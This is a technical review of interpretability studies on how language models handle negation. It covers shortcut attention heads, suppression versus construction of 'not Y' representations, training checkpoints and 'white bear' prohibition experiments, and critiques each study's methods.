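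The third column of results rules out guessing, even though accuracy is near 50%. The preference shifted in the right direction in 95% to 98% of pairs. A model can shift in the right direction and still get the negated prompt wrong. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that "frog" is 400 times as probable as "dog" after "indeed" and three times as probable after "not". The "not" has removed most of the lead, but "frog" is still the more probable word. The measure counts any shift, however small, so it shows that the models respond to "not" but doesn't show that they handle it well.

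The choice of answer words doesn't explain the low accuracy either. When Zhou and colleagues averaged the scores of several right answers and several wrong ones, accuracy on the negated prompts was still only 53% to 64%.

To find out what produces the wrong answers, they restricted every attention head from a chosen layer onwards to the first token and the current one. They didn't remove the heads completely because that might have disrupted the models. Heads put most of their weight on these two positions anyway (64% to 80% on average for these prompts), but the restriction stops them from bringing in information from an earlier word like "amphibian".

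Accuracy on the negated prompts rose to between 64% and 69%. The best layer to start from was always in the second half of the network, and by that layer accuracy on the "indeed" prompts had almost reached its usual level. Zhou and colleagues conclude that some heads in the middle and later layers, which they call shortcut heads, promote "frog" because it is associated with "amphibian", regardless of whether "not" comes between them.

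They picked the best starting layer using the same prompts they report accuracy on, which probably inflates the gain a little. The model also still got about a third of the negated prompts wrong, so shortcut heads can't be the whole explanation. But this is fairly direct evidence that associations can outweigh a "not" that the model has registered.

Training may leave such heads in place because writers mostly deny things their readers might expect. After "Marlow does not", a verb that people associate with Marlow is a good prediction, so a head that ignores the "not" and promotes that verb may lower the loss. The same head does harm on Zhou and colleagues' prompts, where the correct answer is outside the negated category. Nobody has tested this explanation.

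### Building "not Y" and suppressing Y

Much factual recall works by addition. In the prompt "The Colosseum is in the country of", "Colosseum" and "country" can separately raise the score of "Italy". "Not" can't work this way, because it doesn't favour any particular animal by itself. Its correct effect depends on the word it negates, and the additive toy model lacked this kind of combination.

Zhou and colleagues compare two ways a model could combine "not" with the word it negates. With suppression, the model raises the scores of animals in general and lowers the scores of amphibians. With construction, it forms a representation of "not an amphibian" and uses that to raise the scores of suitable words, such as "mammal".

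They traced the process in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. First, heads in the early layers copy information about "not" to the position of the negated word. By layer 4, a simple classifier could predict almost perfectly from the vector at "amphibian" whether "not" came before it. Then heads in the middle layers carry this information to the end of the prompt. Switching off attention around layer 14 of Llama 3.1 sharply reduced accuracy on negated prompts, while switching it off around layer 17 improved accuracy. The shortcut heads therefore seem to act a little later than the heads that carry the negation.

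*Interpreting Negation in GPT-2* (Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues, 2026) also traced negation to a few attention heads in the middle layers of a much smaller model. Switching those heads off weakened the model's response to negation on the paper's own sentences but slightly strengthened it on an outside test.

The logit lens gives some idea of what information the middle layers of Llama 3.1 carry. When the prompt contained "not" and "gas", their attention output promoted "solid". For "not in Asia" it promoted "America", and for places not near the ocean, "inland". Zhou and colleagues had another language model examine the ten most promoted words in each of nine layers. It found at least one word related to "not Y" in more than 80% of the examples. Among the most suppressed words, it found one related to Y in more than 30% of the examples, such as "Europeans" where Y was "Europe". Both counts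 peaked at layer 14, where attention mattered most for answering correctly.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the models use both suppression and construction, and that construction plays the larger part. The criterion behind the 80% was generous, since one related word among 90 was enough. The judging model's instructions also allowed loose matches, such as "remaining" as evidence of "not biodegradable". The suppressed words had as many chances to match and matched less often, but the most suppressed words in a logit lens are often hard to interpret, so the method may be worse at detecting suppression.

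They also looked for individual features in the later MLPs that turn this representation into an answer, and found them in 8 of the roughly 20 examples they inspected by hand. For a list of operating systems that are not open source, one feature promoted "Windows" and ".exe".

Spillover depends on K, the measure of how much two contexts share, and K depends on how differently a model represents them. By layer 4, the vector at a word already depends on whether a "not" came before it, so later layers can learn to treat the two cases differently. However, the change caused by "not" points in roughly the same direction for different words. If the vector for "not an amphibian" were just the vector for "amphibian" plus a fixed "not" vector, the two would still have a lot in common, and K could be large. The representations constructed in the middle layers seem more distinct than that.

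### What the model learns first

Zhou and colleagues ran their test on released copies of OLMo 2 from different points in pretraining. Accuracy on the negated prompts fell sharply early in training, then rose again and levelled off.

An untrained model would get about half the prompts right by chance. If accuracy then drops below that, the model must be favoring the associated word, so a shortcut seems to form early. The later recovery suggests the model gets better at counteracting it. This pattern fits the evidence that networks learn additive statistics before combinations, and it resembles the U-shaped curve that Wei and colleagues found when they compared PaLM models of increasing size.

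However, "not" shifted OLMo 2's preferences in the right direction from an early stage, even while accuracy was poor, so the model didn't simply learn the association first and negation second. The shift probably grew later relative to the association. The early fall in accuracy may also come from the model learning which animals are amphibians, as in Wei and colleagues' explanation of their own curve. Accuracy recovered only partly, and the finished model got just 54% of the negated prompts right.

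These checkpoints track how well the model completes sentences containing "not" about ordinary categories. They don't track what it learned from any particular denial, so they don't show that a model reading "Marlow does not smoke" early in pretraining would come to believe that he smokes, or that one reading it later wouldn't.

### A shared signal and a favoured alternative

Yoon and colleagues, who asked models what is not the capital of Spain, also examined how four open models produce a different answer when they do give one. The researchers worked mainly with Gemma 3 12B, which has 48 layers.

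The word "not" affects the final position of the question mostly through other words. Patching the direct route from "not" to the final position had almost no effect. Information about "not" first reaches the words that specify the type of answer, such as "the capital of", in layers 8 to 11. It then reaches the final position about halfway up the network, as it does in Llama 3.1.

For each pair of questions, Yoon and colleagues subtracted the final vector of the ordinary question from that of the negated one. In layer 22, these differences had an average cosine of 0.85 with their mean, so "not" shifts the vector in a similar direction whatever the question is about. The directions still vary, since a difference with a cosine of 0.85 has a component perpendicular to the mean that is about half as long as the difference itself (√(1 − 0.85²) ≈ 0.53).

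They then subtracted the mean difference from the vector for negated questions, to remove the shared part of the signal. At layer 24, this restored the original answer in 42% of cases, compared with 5% without the intervention. It also worked in Gemma 3 4B. But at the layer they had fixed for the test, it did almost nothing in Llama 3.1 8B (19.7% against 19.6%) and little in Qwen3.5 9B (11.6% against 1.1%). The signal may be easier to remove at other layers in those models, or less of it may lie in a single direction.

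In Gemma 3 12B, three changes follow the signal:

- **Weaker retrieval.** Some heads take less information from the words that point to the original answer. One head in layer 31 put 36% of its attention on such words, "Spain" for instance, in ordinary questions, but only 9% in negated ones.
- **More weight on the type of answer.** Other heads take more from words like "the capital of" and promote the whole category. In a question about colour, one of them promoted "colour" and "pigment".
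- **A favoured alternative.** Certain neurons, the individual units in the MLPs, promote particular members of the category, such as "Paris".

Yoon and colleagues tested whether these components cause the change by resetting five heads and 256 neurons to their values from the ordinary question. The original answer returned in 56% of cases, while resetting randomly chosen heads and neurons did much less to restore the preference for it. Doubling the neurons' response to the "not" lowered the log probability of the original answer by 8.3 and that of the alternative by 1.1, so these neurons favor the alternative mostly by making the original answer less likely.

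By some accounts, people first work out what a negated statement would mean without the "not", then use that to decide what to exclude. The models seem to do something cruder. They make the original answer less likely and a default answer more likely, and the default is much the same whatever the original answer was. So when the default is the original answer, the neurons that promote it are promoting the word the model should avoid.

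### Why the original answer survives

When a model repeated its original answer, the same changes were present but weaker. In these failures, the head in layer 31 reduced its attention to words like "Spain" from 38% to 17%, compared with 9% in successes. Strengthening the changes made Gemma 3 12B give a different answer in 42% of these cases, so in many failures the changes were present but too weak to alter the answer.

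Yoon and colleagues argue that suppression fails when the original answer has too much support. This would explain why models repeat high-confidence answers more often.

One of their tests doesn't support part of this account. They measured how much the selected heads support the original answer when the question has no "not". If stronger retrieval by these heads caused the failures, that support should be higher in failing cases. They found no clear difference in three of the four models, and lower support in the fourth, Gemma 3 4B. The model's confidence must come at least partly from somewhere else.

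Zhou and colleagues attribute the failures to a separate mechanism in later layers that overrides a correct result, while Yoon and colleagues attribute them to a correction that is too weak or favours the wrong answer. Both could be true of the same model, since the contributions of its parts add up. The correction could be too weak to outweigh shortcut heads like those that Zhou and colleagues describe.

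Some of the disagreement may come from the prompts. "Not a gas" leaves few alternatives, so a model can usefully represent it as "solid or liquid". "Not the capital of Spain" leaves thousands of cities with nothing in common, so there is little to construct, and the model may default to a stock answer like "Paris". Some of the evidence for construction is also ambiguous. If "not in Asia" promotes "America", the model may have represented everywhere outside Asia, or it may promote "America" in any prompt about places. One could check whether "not in America" promotes "America" too.

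The models also differ. Zhou and colleagues used only pretrained models, while Yoon and colleagues used post-trained ones. A useful next step would be to switch off late attention in the cases where Yoon and colleagues' models repeated their answers. Removing what five selected heads took from words like "Spain" changed only about 5% of those answers, but left all the other heads in place.

### White bears

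People told not to think of a white bear often find it harder to keep the bear out of mind. Two studies test whether language models show a similar effect, an extreme form of association in which prohibiting a concept makes it more active than mentioning it does.

*Don't Think of the White Bear* gave nine open models instructions such as "Do not mention sheep", followed by up to 1,024 tokens of other text, and measured the probability of the forbidden word coming next. In most models, the word was more probable immediately after the instruction than after the longest stretches of other text, an effect the paper calls "ironic rebound". GPT-OSS-20B showed almost none.

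This comparison can't answer the question about white bears because it doesn't separate the effect of the prohibition from the effect of the word "sheep". The control prompts left out both. Any word that has just appeared in a prompt tends to become more probable for a while, so "sheep" might have followed the same curve after "Do mention sheep".

The study's more informative analysis switched off each of the more than 1,000 heads in Llama 3 8B, one at a time. About 27% of them had been raising the probability of the prohibited word and 30% had been lowering it, but 15 to 20 heads typically accounted for at least 80% of the rebound. The strongest suppressors were in layers 8 to 13 and the strongest amplifiers in layers 12 to 17. In the closely related Llama 3.1, Zhou and colleagues likewise found that the layers that help negation come slightly before those that hurt it.

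In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) did include a condition that mentions the concept without prohibiting it. They gave Llama 3.1 8B prompts such as "Describe an arctic environment", either alone, with a request to include a white bear, or with an instruction not to mention one. They tested 17 concepts and trained probes to estimate from the model's activations, on a scale from 0 to 1, whether the concept was present. The table gives the average scores at the words connected with the concept.

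| Layer | Concept absent | "Do not mention" | "Include" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.219 | 0.802 | 0.802 |
| 4 | 0.073 | 0.883 | 0.873 |
| 12 | 0.140 | 0.830 | 0.903 |
| 20 | 0.237 | 0.863 | 0.901 |
| 32 | 0.258 | 0.846 | 0.870 |

The prohibited concept was far more detectable than an absent one, but in most layers slightly less detectable than a requested one. Ramnauth and Scassellati conclude that models don't consistently show the white bear effect in its strong form. Much of the gap between prohibited and absent concepts arises because the prompt names the prohibited one. At layer 0, before any attention, prohibited and requested concepts get identical scores because the probe is applied to the same words.

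They found one large exception when they read only the last token of the prompt. At layer 3, the score was 0.67 after a prohibition, 0.37 after a request and 0.39 with the concept absent. Word order may explain this. "Do not mention white bear" ends with the concept, while "Include white bear in the description" does not, and an early layer might mostly reflect nearby words.

The effect on what the model wrote was small. The outputs' similarity to the concept averaged 0.284 after a prohibition, 0.275 with the concept absent and 0.395 after a request to include it. Similarity was higher after an unrelated prohibition, such as "Do not mention flowers" (0.299), than after a direct one. That comparison isn't quite fair, because Ramnauth and Scassellati excluded outputs that named the prohibited concept but kept outputs that named the concept in the other conditions. The reported rate of 0% for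 naming a prohibited concept therefore partly reflects this selection. The count for direct prohibitions is 33 short of the full 408 outputs. If all 33 named the concept, the real rate was about 8%, close to the 10% without any instruction.

A few attention heads put more weight on the concept's words after a prohibition than after a request. The largest difference was in layer 14, close to where Zhou and colleagues found that the same model processes negation. These heads could be keeping the concept active, as Ramnauth and Scassellati suggest, or applying the "not" to it. The data are correlational, so they can't distinguish these two explanations.

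### What a denial might change in the weights

These studies show association and negation competing while a model reads a prompt. None of the experiments on heads and probes trained a model on a denial and examined the result, so they can't show how training on "Marlow does not smoke" would change a model's weights.

Training on "Marlow does not smoke" raises the probability of "smoke" after "Marlow does not". It could do so by strengthening shortcut heads, the attention heads that link Marlow to smoking and ignore the "not". That would also make "smoke" more likely in affirmative sentences about Marlow. Alternatively, training could change parts of the model that respond only when there is a "not", with little effect on the affirmative sentences.

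The constructed representation of "not smoking" can't help the model predict "smoke", because the model forms it by combining "not" with the negated word at that word's position, once it has read "smoke". The representation can help predict only the text that follows. If the sentence ends there, training does little to make the model connect Marlow with not smoking. If the text goes on to say that he turned down a cigarette, the representation helps predict that. This is a mechanical reason to expect the model to learn more from denials followed by their consequences than from bare denials.

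One could test this with three copies of a model: one trained on bare denials about invented people, one trained on the same denials followed by their consequences, and one with neither kind of training. One would then ask each copy "Does Marlow smoke?" with late attention on and then off. If bare denials had mainly strengthened shortcut heads, switching those heads off should lower the probability of "yes" more in the first copy than in the other two.
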